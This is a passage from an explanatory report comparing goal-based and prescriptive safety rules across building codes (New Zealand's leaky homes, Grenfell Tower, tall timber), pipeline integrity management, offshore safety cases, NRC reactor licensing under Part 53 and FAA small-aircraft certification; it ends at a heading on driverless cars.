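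Both also criticised the lack of accountability. In the final part of the investigation, excerpts of which Andrew Laxon published, Hunn's group described developers who liquidated their companies as soon as a project was complete, leaving owners with nobody to sue. The commission that designed the reform had proposed a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses, but the government left it out of the Act. The government also dropped a proposed requirement for waterproofing to prevent building materials from deteriorating. This omission left a gap in the goals, although E2 already prohibited the damage that these walls suffered.

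May believes that the old prescriptive rules would not have prevented the leaks, since similar walls failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States. May's further claim that New Zealand would very likely have caught the problem under those rules before it became a crisis is more doubtful. According to figures Hunn's group collected, more than half of the 800 or so condominium complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 leaked, affecting an estimated 50,000 units. The city stopped most construction with one common type of cladding in January 1996, three years after revised guidelines had failed to solve the problem. Vancouver still had a crisis, even though it acted faster than New Zealand, where opposition MPs said the Authority had received warnings as early as 1995.

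### New Zealand's changes since

A new Building Act in 2004 required councils to be accredited before issuing building consents. Private bodies could also apply, but Layton, writing in about 2011, found that none was accredited. The government also revised the acceptable solution for moisture, though BRANZ later acknowledged that it had done so without rigorous scientific or engineering data.

More recently the government has relaxed some controls. It has made products certified overseas easier to use, and amendments to the Act in October 2025 let people build small stand-alone dwellings without a building consent. The building minister announced in the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026) that plumbers and drainlayers could apply to certify their own work from 7 September 2026. The following month ministers ordered a review of whether more low-risk work could go ahead without consent,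 according to the New Zealand Government's *Regulation Ministry sets sites on building sector* (2026). AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* warns that defects may go unnoticed if external checks are removed.

Under the New Zealand Government's *Building Amendment Bill*, introduced in 2026, each party liable for a building defect would owe only its own share of the owner's loss. At present an owner can recover the whole loss from any liable party, which often means the council, because the builder has gone. To protect owners, the bill would make designers carry insurance and would require home warranties on larger residential jobs, much as the reformers had proposed before 1991. The warranties would have to cover defects for at least one year and structural defects for at least ten. An owner who discovered a leak in the fifth year might therefore have to show that it had caused structural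 damage. The bill would also let councils transfer their consenting work to private bodies.

### Grenfell Tower

England replaced most of its detailed building regulations with general requirements in 1985. Requirement B4 says that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", given the building's height, use and position. The official guidance, Approved Document B, offered two main ways to satisfy this in buildings over 18 metres tall. A designer could choose components with specified fire ratings, or have a laboratory build a large sample of the whole wall and light a fire at its base.

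For the outer surface, the component route accepted a Class 0 rating, which was based on small tests of how readily flame spread over a product's surface and how much heat the product gave off. An aluminium composite panel has two thin metal sheets around a core. Because the flame in a small surface test meets the metal, a panel could receive Class 0 even if its core was polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The rating was therefore a poor guide to how such a panel would behave on a tall building once fire reached the core.

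In 2016, contractors finished refurbishing Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, using cladding panels with polyethylene cores over combustible insulation. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire reached the cladding and spread over the building, killing 72 people. The public inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that the walls did not comply with B4. The general requirement therefore applied to the new panels but had not prevented their use.

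The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, explained why. In 2001, panels with polyethylene cores had burned violently in a large-scale test for the government, which neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. Approved Document B was defective, and many in the industry treated it as if it were the law. The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among manufacturers. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale test in 2014 using fire-resisting boards that it then left out of its marketing. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld results showing that they performed much worse when folded into cassettes, the form fitted at Grenfell. A better test would have corrected the weakness of Class 0, but could not alone have stopped manufacturers from misdescribing what they had tested.

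Judith Hackitt, the engineer who led a separate review for the government, recommended in 2018 that England repair its outcome-based system. The government went further and, from December 2018, banned combustible materials, with some exceptions, from the external walls of new blocks of flats and certain other buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up. B4 remains in force alongside the ban. Under the ban, an inspector can compare a product's fire classification with a fixed list, though the classification still depends on honest testing.

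New building rules do little to make existing walls safer. More than nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire, MPs were still examining a bill to speed up the removal of dangerous cladding (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*).

### Tall timber

A prescriptive code held back cross-laminated timber, which later proved acceptable. European manufacturers developed the material in the 1990s by gluing boards in crosswise layers to make large, strong panels. Thick timber chars slowly, and the char protects the wood beneath it, so a panel can carry its load for a long time in a fire.

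The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, classified buildings by what they were made of. It limited heavy timber buildings to 85 feet and timber offices to six storeys. The 2015 edition recognised cross-laminated timber but did not raise these limits. There was some reason for caution, because the glue sometimes softened in fire tests and charred layers fell off, exposing fresh wood and reviving the fire. The industry later revised its product standard to exclude such glues.

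The code's publisher, the International Code Council, set up a committee on tall timber buildings at the end of 2015. In 2017 researchers lit five fires in full-size furnished apartments at a federal laboratory in Maryland, varying the amount of exposed timber and the use of sprinklers. In the tests without sprinklers, the fires consumed the furnishings and then died down. The Council's members approved new rules for the 2021 edition, which was published in late 2020. It allowed timber buildings of up to 18 storeys if noncombustible material covered the timber, up to 12 with limited exposed timber, and up to nine with more.

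The process took about five years from the committee's creation to publication, and longer in places that were slow to adopt the new edition. Meanwhile, developers could apply for alternative approval, because the code had long let local officials accept designs at least equivalent to what it prescribed. Carbon12, an eight-storey timber building in Portland, Oregon, opened in 2018 after obtaining special approval. The 25-storey Ascent tower in Milwaukee, finished in 2022, exceeded even the new limit. But each developer had to pay for its own engineering case without knowing whether the official would accept it.

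England's general requirements allowed a nine-storey block of cross-laminated timber flats at Murray Grove in London in 2009. The 2018 ban was a response to plastic-cored panels and combustible insulation, but it also prevents developers from using structural timber in the external walls of new blocks that tall.

### Comparing the cases

In New Zealand and England, the codes' goals still applied to the new claddings, but the people who had to check them lacked either a suitable test or honest results. The American code, although prescriptive, had an alternative route much like New Zealand's. The difference was that American officials demanded more evidence. An American timber tower needed fire tests and a detailed engineering case, while a New Zealand cladding often needed only an appraisal. This suggests that a flexible code should require more evidence the further a product departs from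 what inspectors know, even though that delays some good products.

A few well-known cases cannot show how often performance codes fail, or whether prescriptive codes fail less. People investigate disasters, but rarely a new product that has worked well for 30 years. New Zealand also changed its code, who inspected its buildings, the timber it used and the style of its houses within a few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the code.

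A list of failures also omits whatever a flexible code saved. Layton tried to compare the losses with the savings for New Zealand. Layton converted PwC's figure of NZ$11.3 billion into 1991 prices, discounted later repairs at 8 percent a year, removed leaks that would have happened anyway and made some smaller adjustments, which reduced the figure to about NZ$1.43 billion. Builders put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion between 1993 and 2005, also in 1991 prices, so Layton concluded that the reform could have paid for itself if it made building just over 1.8 percent more productive.

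That threshold is too low, because Layton discounted the repairs but not the building work. Discounting the building work too, assuming it was spread evenly over the period, raises the threshold to about 3.5 percent. Dyer's estimate of the damage would make it several times higher. Layton also left out the cost of illness because it was hard to quantify. The productivity gain was hard to quantify too, so Layton could say only how large it needed to be.

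## Pipelines and offshore platforms

Regulators of pipelines and oil platforms go further than building codes do and require operators to keep looking for dangers themselves, because the dangers can change after construction. A building inspector usually judges a wall once, before anyone moves in, but a gas pipeline can stay in service for 60 years while its steel corrodes and a town grows up around it. *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, reports that operators had installed 57 percent of the US gas transmission network before 1970.

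### From specifications to risk programmes

The first federal pipeline rules came largely from standards that the industry had already written, and many were fixed specifications. In its case studies, the National Academies committee cites rules that copper gas mains must have walls at least 0.065 inches thick and that operators of oil pipelines must inspect their mainline valves at least twice a year. Other rules specify a required result. For example, an operator may use any coating that sticks to the steel, resists cracking and withstands handling.

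Each of these rules deals with one danger. After several bad accidents in the 1990s, federal regulators concluded that many failures combined several causes, such as old digging damage, a design error and an operator's mistake. They could not write a rule for every combination. From 2000 they required operators of large oil pipelines to run an *integrity-management* programme, in which the operator finds and ranks its own risks. A similar rule for gas transmission lines took effect in February 2004, and in 2006 Congress told regulators to extend the approach to local gas networks. The older specifications stayed in force alongside the new requirements.

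### One cycle of integrity management

For a gas transmission line, the cycle runs as follows.

1. The operator finds its *high-consequence areas*, where a rupture would hurt the most people. One permitted method draws a circle around each point on the pipe, with a radius in feet of 0.69 × √(*p* × *d*²), where *p* is the maximum pressure in pounds per square inch and *d* is the diameter in inches. A 30-inch pipe at 400 pounds per square inch gives a radius of 414 feet. If the circle contains at least 20 occupied buildings, or a site such as a school or hospital, the pipe there enters the programme.
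2. The operator lists the threats to each stretch of pipe. Corrosion gets worse with time, manufacturing flaws usually stay as they are, and a careless excavator can strike on any day. The operator must also consider how threats combine.
3. It estimates the risk from each threat, usually as likelihood multiplied by consequences. It may use expert judgement, a scoring system, scenarios or calculated probabilities. Scores can rank an operator's own pipes, but only probabilities give an absolute figure, such as deaths per mile per year.
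4. It inspects the pipe, starting with the riskiest stretches. It can send a sensor-carrying device called a "smart pig" through the pipe, or fill the pipe with water at high pressure. For corrosion it can also use *direct assessment*, which means surveying the line from above ground and digging it up at selected points.
5. It repairs the defects it finds. For dangers that inspection cannot reveal, it takes other measures, such as installing automatic shut-off valves or training staff.
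6. It combines the results with its maintenance and construction records and begins again. It must reinspect the pipe within seven years.

This design works well when circumstances change. When a suburb is built beside a pipe, the pipe enters the programme at step 1. An operator can use an inspection technology outside the three main methods if the technology meets certain conditions and the operator notifies PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, 180 days in advance. Neither case requires an amendment to the rule. But an error early in the cycle carries through to the end, because the operator chooses the inspection based on the list of threats.

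### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas line ruptured in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The line ran through a high-consequence area, and PG&E had included it in its programme.

The pipe had a lengthwise weld so poor that the flaw was visible when workers laid it in 1956, but PG&E's computerised records described the pipe as seamless. Because of the bad records, PG&E did not list manufacturing defects as a threat to this stretch. It listed corrosion, and in 2009 it used direct assessment, which cannot find a bad seam. The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* says inaccurate records had also played a part in a PG&E gas leak in San Francisco in 1981, and it calls the company's recurring deficiencies a systemic problem.

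The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had audited PG&E's programme without detecting its inadequacies. The NTSB named this failure as a contributing cause and also criticised the protocols that federal and state inspectors used.

A pressure test would probably have exposed the weld. Federal rules had required this test for new pipelines since 1970 but exempted existing ones, which could keep running at the highest pressure they had reached in the previous five years. The NTSB counted the federal exemption and a similar Californian one among the causes. The performance test was still a good one in 2010, but the rules did not require it for the pipes that most needed it. In 2019 PHMSA required operators to re-establish safe pressures for many of these older lines and gave them until 2035 to finish.

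PG&E also misled investigators. In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of five pipeline-safety violations and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. PG&E had given the NTSB a policy under which it ignored pressure increases of up to 10 percent when deciding whether old manufacturing defects had become dangerous. It then withdrew the document, saying it was an unapproved draft, although its staff had been following the policy.

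Two other accidents in the NTSB's study involved different steps of the cycle. Before a pipe ruptured near Palm City, Florida, in 2009, its operator had left it out of the programme because it overlooked a nearby high school. The operator had inspected the pipe anyway, but with a tool that could not reliably detect lengthwise cracks. Near Sissonville, West Virginia, an operator found corrosion on two lines in high-consequence areas but did not apply what it had learned to a connected third line outside those areas, which burst in 2012.

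### Did the programmes reduce accidents?

The NTSB compared the ten years before the gas rule with the ten years after it. Significant incidents, meaning those that killed or hospitalised someone or did costly damage, rose from an average of 0.13 a year per 1,000 miles of pipe to 0.19. Most of the rise came before 2004, and the rate then levelled off. Changing prices may account for some of the rise, because they affect which incidents count as costly.

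The programmes apply only in high-consequence areas, so incidents there are a better test of their effect. PHMSA did not report the mileage in these areas until 2010, so nobody can calculate their incident rate from before the rule. From 2010 to 2013 the areas contained 7 percent of the mileage but had 11 percent of the incidents. The NTSB concluded that the rule had kept corrosion and material failures low, but found no evidence that incidents in these areas had declined overall.

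Dividing the NTSB's counts by its mileage figures shows how little data there is behind the favourable half of that conclusion:

| Incidents per 1,000 miles a year, 2010–2013 | High-consequence areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, or failure of the pipe or weld | 0.06 (5 incidents) | 0.09 (95 incidents) |
| All other causes | 0.46 (37 incidents) | 0.21 (238 incidents) |

At the rate seen elsewhere, the high-consequence areas would have had about seven corrosion and material failures. They had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Federal rules also require operators to run pipes at lower stress in populated places, so these areas would probably have fewer such failures even without the programmes. The high rate of other incidents is not good evidence against the programmes either, because towns have more excavation and more property that a small accident can damage.

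A separate 2016 evaluation for the Department of Transportation found no clear evidence of the expected safety gains, particularly for gas transmission. It gave more credit to other rules, especially those requiring operators to prevent digging damage. The National Academies committee reported this result without examining whether it was credible.

State inspectors also had trouble checking operators' work. They generally worked through a 132-page protocol, which one told the NTSB was "basically a paper audit". In a survey, only 3 of 22 state inspectors said their programme had a standard set of follow-up questions to get operators to show their data. State-regulated operators also seem to have used weaker inspection methods. Among pipes that had significant incidents and could have taken a smart pig without much difficulty, interstate operators had used one in 60 percent of cases, and intrastate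 operators in only 12 percent.

The smallest gas utilities serve a few hundred customers and have few engineers. PHMSA supported software that drafts a risk plan from their answers to questions about the network. State inspectors check local networks' plans with an 11-page form. This approach is sensible for small utilities, but it gives up much of the local judgement that was the reason for having integrity management programmes. PHMSA has also added requirements for how larger operators validate risk models and rank repairs, and some in the industry complain that integrity management is becoming prescriptive.

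### A rule tied to an edition from 2001

Federal pipeline rules incorporate specific editions of more than 60 industry standards, and each edition stays binding until PHMSA amends the rule. Officials told the National Academies committee that they struggled to keep up, partly because the standards cite other standards.

The rules for liquefied natural gas (LNG) have fallen far behind the industry. LNG is natural gas cooled into a liquid so that it is easier to store and ship. In 2004 PHMSA's predecessor tied the LNG rules to the 2001 edition of NFPA 59A, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. At the time, most American LNG plants imported gas or stored it for cold days. The United States has since become the largest LNG exporter, and engineers have developed new equipment, such as "membrane" tanks with a thin steel liner inside load-bearing concrete. Yet eCFR's *Liquefied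 Natural Gas Facilities* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the rules still relied on the 2001 edition, except for two provisions on storage tanks that used the 2006 edition.

The delay occurred despite repeated instructions to update the rules, which are listed in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), a request for public comment. Congress ordered new rules for small LNG plants in 2016, and a presidential order set a deadline of May 2020 for a general update. Congress's auditors criticised PHMSA that August, and in December Congress ordered risk-based rules for large plants by 27 December 2023. PHMSA missed both deadlines. In May 2025 it was considering the 2023 edition, but the association issued another before PHMSA published a proposal on 3 November 2026. That proposal, *Pipeline Safety* (2026), would adopt the 2026 edition and describes the 2001 one as "seven editions out of date". The public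 has until 4 January 2027 to comment, so the 2001 edition remains the law.

In the meantime, an operator that wants to use a method the rules do not allow can apply for a *special permit*, which exempts it from a rule if it meets certain conditions. *The LNG Rulebook Runs on a 2001 Standard* (Gayed, 2026) reports that PHMSA expects the new edition to let operators use membrane tanks and other newer equipment without a special permit. These permits keep an old rule from blocking a good method altogether, and they give the regulator experience with the method. The steel requirements for high-pressure pipelines, for example, grew out of permits PHMSA granted before writing a general rule in 2008. But as with tall timber buildings, each applicant has to make its own case and wait for a decision.

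Adopting the newest edition automatically would be faster, but it would let a private committee change the law and might weaken some protections. The 2026 edition would require certain important structures to withstand a wind expected once in 1,700 years. PHMSA proposes to require a 10,000-year wind at the large import and export terminals, which would raise the design wind speed in Cameron, Louisiana, from 150 to 172 miles per hour. Over a 50-year life, the chance of a wind exceeding the design speed is about 2.9 percent under the 2026 edition and 0.5 percent under PHMSA's proposal. The existing federal rule already includes the 0.5 percent criterion as one way to comply.

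At present an operator must keep a zone around its plant and calculate the zone's size with named computer models, unless PHMSA approves another. The proposal would also let an operator instead estimate the risk to people nearby and compare it with numerical limits. For sensitive sites outside the plant, the limit is a risk to an individual of 3 in 10 million a year. Gayed reports that operators would need no advance approval for this route or for their modelling software. That would remove an obstacle to better models, but it would also make it easier for an operator to choose a model that favours the site it already wants, unless PHMSA has the staff to check the work afterwards.

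In April 2026 PHMSA tried a quicker procedure for simpler updates, issuing a batch of "direct final rules" that adopted newer editions of other standards. Van Ness Feldman (2026), a law firm, explains that each rule would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless PHMSA received an adverse comment, in which case the agency would withdraw it and start an ordinary rulemaking. The quicker procedure should work for updates that nobody opposes.

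### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Britain changed its offshore rules after a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum had built to produce oil and later equipped to process gas as well. The platform's firewalls could hold back burning oil but not an explosion. On 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The escaping gas exploded and broke through the firewalls, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

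Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed the weaknesses in how crews handed over maintenance work. Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. He recommended that each installation have a *safety case*, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

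In a safety case, the operator identifies the accidents that could kill many people and shows that it has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, it must add precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator must accept the case before the installation can operate. The operator must review it at least every five years and get a revised version accepted before making a major change. Today, an operator converting a platform from oil to gas would have to reconsider its firewalls even if no regulation mentioned them. Some AI developers and researchers have since borrowed the idea of a safety case.

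Britain used specific rules as well as safety cases. In 1989, well before safety cases became law, the government required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines connected to platforms. A specific rule was quicker because the inquiry's evidence had already made the danger and the remedy clear.

An accepted safety case does not prove that an installation's equipment works. Between 2004 and 2007, British inspectors examined nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, although every installation needed an accepted case to operate.

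### Norway and the United States

Norway had its own disaster in March 1980, when the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a rig used as living quarters, capsized and killed 123 people. During the 1980s the government moved from detailed inspection to "internal control", which requires companies to supervise their own compliance. Most Norwegian rules now state goals, and official guidelines recommend technical standards that work much like the acceptable solutions in building codes. The regulator consents to major activities but avoids approving a company's whole safety system, so that the company stays responsible. Verification is again the weak point. Norway's Auditor General reported in 2019 that in several cases the regulator had failed to check whether companies had corrected the breaches it found.

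Before 2010, American offshore rules were more specific, prescribing equipment and test intervals, and risk-management programmes were voluntary. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, ran a *negative-pressure test*, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas flows in. The crew misread an abnormal result as a pass. The well blew out that night, killing 11 workers. Federal rules did not require this test or define a passing result.

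The government responded with both prescriptive and performance-based rules. In October 2010 it made negative-pressure tests compulsory for many wells and required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management programme, based on an industry practice first published in 1993. In 2013 it added a requirement for independent audits. In 2016 it issued a detailed rule on well control, which one administration relaxed in 2019 and the next partly restored in 2023.

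| | United Kingdom | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk document | Safety case for each installation | Company's own management system | Safety and environmental management programme |
| Regulator's role before work starts | Accepts the safety case | Consents to major activities | Issues drilling permits but does not approve the programme |
| Technical rules | Mostly goals, with guidance | Mostly goals, with recommended standards | Many binding specifications |

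British and Norwegian offshore workers also have formal roles in developing, reviewing and carrying out safety rules. The National Academies committee found that American offshore workers had no unions, and it could not obtain their views directly. This could matter a good deal, since platform workers are well placed to notice when a company ignores its own plan.

The National Academies case studies do not support the conclusion, drawn from Deepwater Horizon, that the North Sea approach is safer. They cover pipelines in the United States and Canada as well as the three offshore regimes, but the committee wrote that it did not intend to assess the regimes' relative effectiveness.

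### Judging rules against rare disasters

Mandatory risk programmes can adapt to a new sensor, a new suburb or a converted platform without a change to the regulations. But San Bruno shows how much they depend on the operator's records and honesty, and on auditors who can check more than the paperwork. It is much harder to establish how many disasters they prevent.

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory, which is encouraging, but luck could explain it. If such a disaster would happen once every 25 years on average without safety cases, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still be e^(−33/25), or about 27 percent.

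Regulators can learn more from smaller events that might have become disasters. Since about 2000, Norway has tracked gas leaks, well-control incidents and similar warnings across its offshore industry, and has surveyed workers. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends collecting such data but cautions that it may not predict major accidents well enough to be the basis for a legal limit. American pipeline operators have been reluctant to share their data, reportedly because they fear lawsuits.

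The choice of warning signs also matters. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work because of an injury. That record reflected everyday accidents such as falls, and was weak evidence that the crew could control the well.

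## Reactors, aircraft and cars whose rules assumed one technology

Pipeline and offshore platform regulators mostly dealt with changes to familiar equipment. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and road transport have had to judge machines that lack something the rule writers assumed would be there, such as water in a reactor or a driver in a car.

### Reactor rules written for water

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is a *light-water reactor*, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the main licensing rules, Part 50, in 1956. In 1989 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), added Part 52, which lets a company get a single licence to build and operate a plant. Regulators licensed a few other designs early on, but most of the detail they added to the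 rules concerned water-cooled plants. The NRC's overview of its newest rule, *Part 53*, repeats the agency's 2012 statement to Congress that its safety philosophy suited any reactor, but "the specific and prescriptive aspects" of its rules focused on the existing fleet.

The rule on emergency cooling assumes a light-water reactor. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its water, the fuel keeps producing heat, so backup systems must flood the core. The rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel to 2,200°F, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant and have no such tubes. Another rule concerns *pressurised thermal shock*, in which cold emergency water hits a hot steel vessel that is still under pressure. The vessel can crack if years of radiation have made the steel brittle. A sodium-cooled reactor runs at low pressure, and nobody would inject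 water into it, because sodium reacts violently with water.

In a draft paper, NRC (2021), the agency's staff reviewed the rules one by one and found that the emergency-cooling limits did not apply to designs other than light-water reactors. Some other rules set a performance standard for every reactor but described conditions, or required methods of compliance, that existed only in light-water plants. Some provisions of Part 52 applied to every applicant but cross-referenced rules in Part 50 that covered only light-water reactors. An applicant could therefore need an exemption from showing how it complied with a rule that did not apply to it. To grant one, the NRC had to find that the exemption was lawful, posed no undue risk and was consistent with national security, and that at least one of the listed special circumstances was present.

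TerraPower took this route for the sodium-cooled reactor it is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its subsidiary applied for a construction permit under Part 50 in March 2024 and asked for four exemptions. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the staff granted three, deferred the fourth to the operating licence and added another. The Commission authorised the permit on 4 March 2026. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the NRC's first for a commercial power reactor not cooled by light water.

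The old rules did not block this design, and the review took less than two years. But TerraPower had held long discussions before applying, and the staff reviewed 13 of its technical reports alongside the application. The next developer must justify its own exemptions, as with the special permits for pipelines.

### The long argument over Part 53

In 2006 the NRC set out early ideas for a rule covering all reactor types. It later issued policy statements and guidance but, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), made no formal change to its regulations. In 2019 Congress passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which required a "technology-inclusive" licensing framework by the end of 2027.

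The NRC staff began discussing drafts in public in 2020. By 2022 they had written two complete alternatives, Framework A and Framework B. Framework A relied heavily on estimates of risk, while B kept closer to the traditional analysis of light-water plants. The Commission dropped B before publishing a proposed rule in October 2024. Applicants who prefer the traditional analysis can still use Parts 50 and 52, because the new rule is optional.

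Common Dreams (2022) reported a warning from Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the drafts could allow untested reactors to be built in crowded cities without evacuation plans or security forces. Developers, however, found the drafts too rigid, and some called them unusable. The agency received 152 submissions on the proposed rule, and its published replies, NRC (2026), show how hard it was to satisfy even the industry. The NRC left unchanged two provisions that had drawn opposite objections. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, objected that the words "design features and programmatic controls must be provided" were themselves prescriptive. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, complained that the rule was too vague because it limited the radiation dose from an accident without stating how often such an accident could happen.

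The NRC issued the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, about 20 months before Congress's deadline. The final rule gives applicants more choice than the proposal did. According to *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, applicants no longer have to base their case on a full probabilistic risk assessment, which a new technology may lack the data to support. They also need to use NRC-endorsed engineering codes only for the equipment that matters most to safety.

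### How an applicant shows compliance

A *probabilistic risk assessment* traces the chains of failures that could release radiation and estimates how often each would happen. Under Part 53 an applicant uses such an assessment, another systematic study of risk, or both. eCFR's *Subpart C—Design and Analysis Requirements* gives most of the steps:

1. The applicant identifies what could go wrong at its particular plant, including human error, equipment failure, earthquakes and floods.
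2. It selects *design-basis accidents* from these events and analyses them on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, it may count only on equipment that it has classed as safety-related. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, which is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year from all sources.
3. For other events, it proposes overall measures of risk and a target for each. The targets must be "acceptable to" the NRC, in the words of eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*.
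4. It shows by analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience that each safety feature does what the analysis assumes.
5. It updates the risk analysis at least every five years until the plant closes for good.

Part 53 therefore mixes three kinds of rule. The dose limit is a performance standard, the five-year update is management-based, and some requirements are still prescriptive. Builders must use fire-resistant materials wherever practical and install systems to detect and put out fires. The plant must have either an alarm for accidental chain reactions in stored fuel, or both radiation monitors and proof that the fuel's multiplication factor stays below 0.95, with 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence. This factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and a chain reaction dies out if it is below 1. The 0.95 limit works for any coolant because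 it describes the physics of the fuel.

The NRC left out several older requirements, including Part 50's list of general design criteria. It also dropped the *single-failure criterion*, under which a safety system must still work if any one component fails, however unlikely that failure is. The law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that an applicant still may not rely solely on one engineered feature or human action, but may count the reactor's inherent characteristics as a layer of protection.

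The phrase "acceptable to" will probably help the rule last, since the NRC can accept different targets for different reactors without amending it. It also makes the rule harder to apply. The Breakthrough Institute objects that Part 53 never defines "safe enough", and expects most applicants to be cautious and use established benchmarks. If they do, guidance and early decisions will set the standard in practice.

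### Judging rare accidents by models

Hybrid Power Technologies suggested limiting accidents that cause a dose of 25 rem to one in 10,000 years of operation. Operating experience could not confirm that a new design meets this limit, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or 300 years of operation by 100 identical reactors. Romney Duffey, another commenter, told the NRC that such low frequencies cannot be verified because they lie outside human experience. A third commenter wanted a small panel of experts to judge each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. Those years of operation would reveal common faults but provide little evidence about the frequency of an accident expected once in 10,000 years.

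Defenders of risk assessment can point out that engineers calculate the final figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, which they can test. It is harder to test how often these parts fail together. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of two backup pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared manufacturing fault, they fail together almost 11 times as often. An estimate that wrongly assumes independence can therefore be far too low, even with years of good data on each component.

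The NRC conceded that applications for new types of reactor would be hard to prepare and review. Its main reply was that safety does not depend on the risk estimate alone, because the rule also requires the pessimistic accident analysis and several layers of protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) likewise accepts that risk measures alone cannot assure adequate protection. The NRC's reply is a good answer to the charge that Part 53 leaves everything to models. But the rule requires layers of protection because nobody can measure the result, which weakens the claim that it is purely performance-based.

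The NRC will not check the result continuously either. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that the risk targets "do not constitute a real-time requirement". Much will depend on how well NRC staff examine an applicant's analysis, and they have less time to do it. In *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), an NRC official told Nuclear News that designs should get approval in 18 months or less. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) describes simultaneous legal changes as overwhelming the agency.

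In April 2026 the NRC also proposed to let reactor applicants rely partly on earlier authorisations by the Department of Energy. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, criticised the department for replacing hundreds of pages of detailed reactor requirements with vague ones that are hard to enforce. The NRC has said that an earlier authorisation would not replace its own review, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

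### Small aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a similar change more quickly. Part 23 of its rules covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds. The old version divided them by weight and engine type and set detailed requirements. For example, a single-engine aeroplane had to be able to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. The Cirrus SR20, approved in 1998, carries a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. The spin rule did not allow for this, so Cirrus had to persuade the FAA that its design was equally safe.

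A joint study by the FAA and industry recommended reorganising Part 23 in 2009. In 2013 Congress ordered a new rule by December 2015. The FAA issued it a year late, in December 2016, and it took effect in August 2017. On loss of control, the new text requires only that an ordinary single-engine aeroplane not tend to depart from controlled flight inadvertently. Standards from ASTM International, a private body, now contain most of the technical detail. A manufacturer can use these or propose another method, but the FAA must accept the method first. It accepted the first 63 methods in May 2018 by notice, without amending the rule. The FAA thus keeps a veto without tying manufacturers to an old edition of a standard, as the liquefied gas rules tie operators to one from 2001.

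Manufacturers also learn from the accepted methods what counts as proof. Montgomery and colleagues describe an FAA rule for commercial spaceflight that requires crew members to "demonstrate an ability to withstand the stresses of space flight" but does not specify how, or how many times. They think that an agency may have to wait before setting a test for a technology this new, but should publish one once the industry matures.

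There is little evidence on whether the new Part 23 has made approvals faster or cheaper. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the FAA lacked adequate measures of the rule's effect. Comparison is also difficult because manufacturers often modify old designs, which can stay under older rules, and the FAA still accepts most of the old Part 23 as one way to meet the new one.

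The new rule also did not settle how to approve electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Joby Aviation had planned to have its air taxi approved under Part 23 with some special conditions. In 2022 the FAA decided to treat such aircraft as a special class and write criteria for each model, borrowing heavily from Part 23. The rule's broad requirements were mostly suitable for air taxis, but it applied only to aircraft classed as airplanes.

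### Cars without drivers

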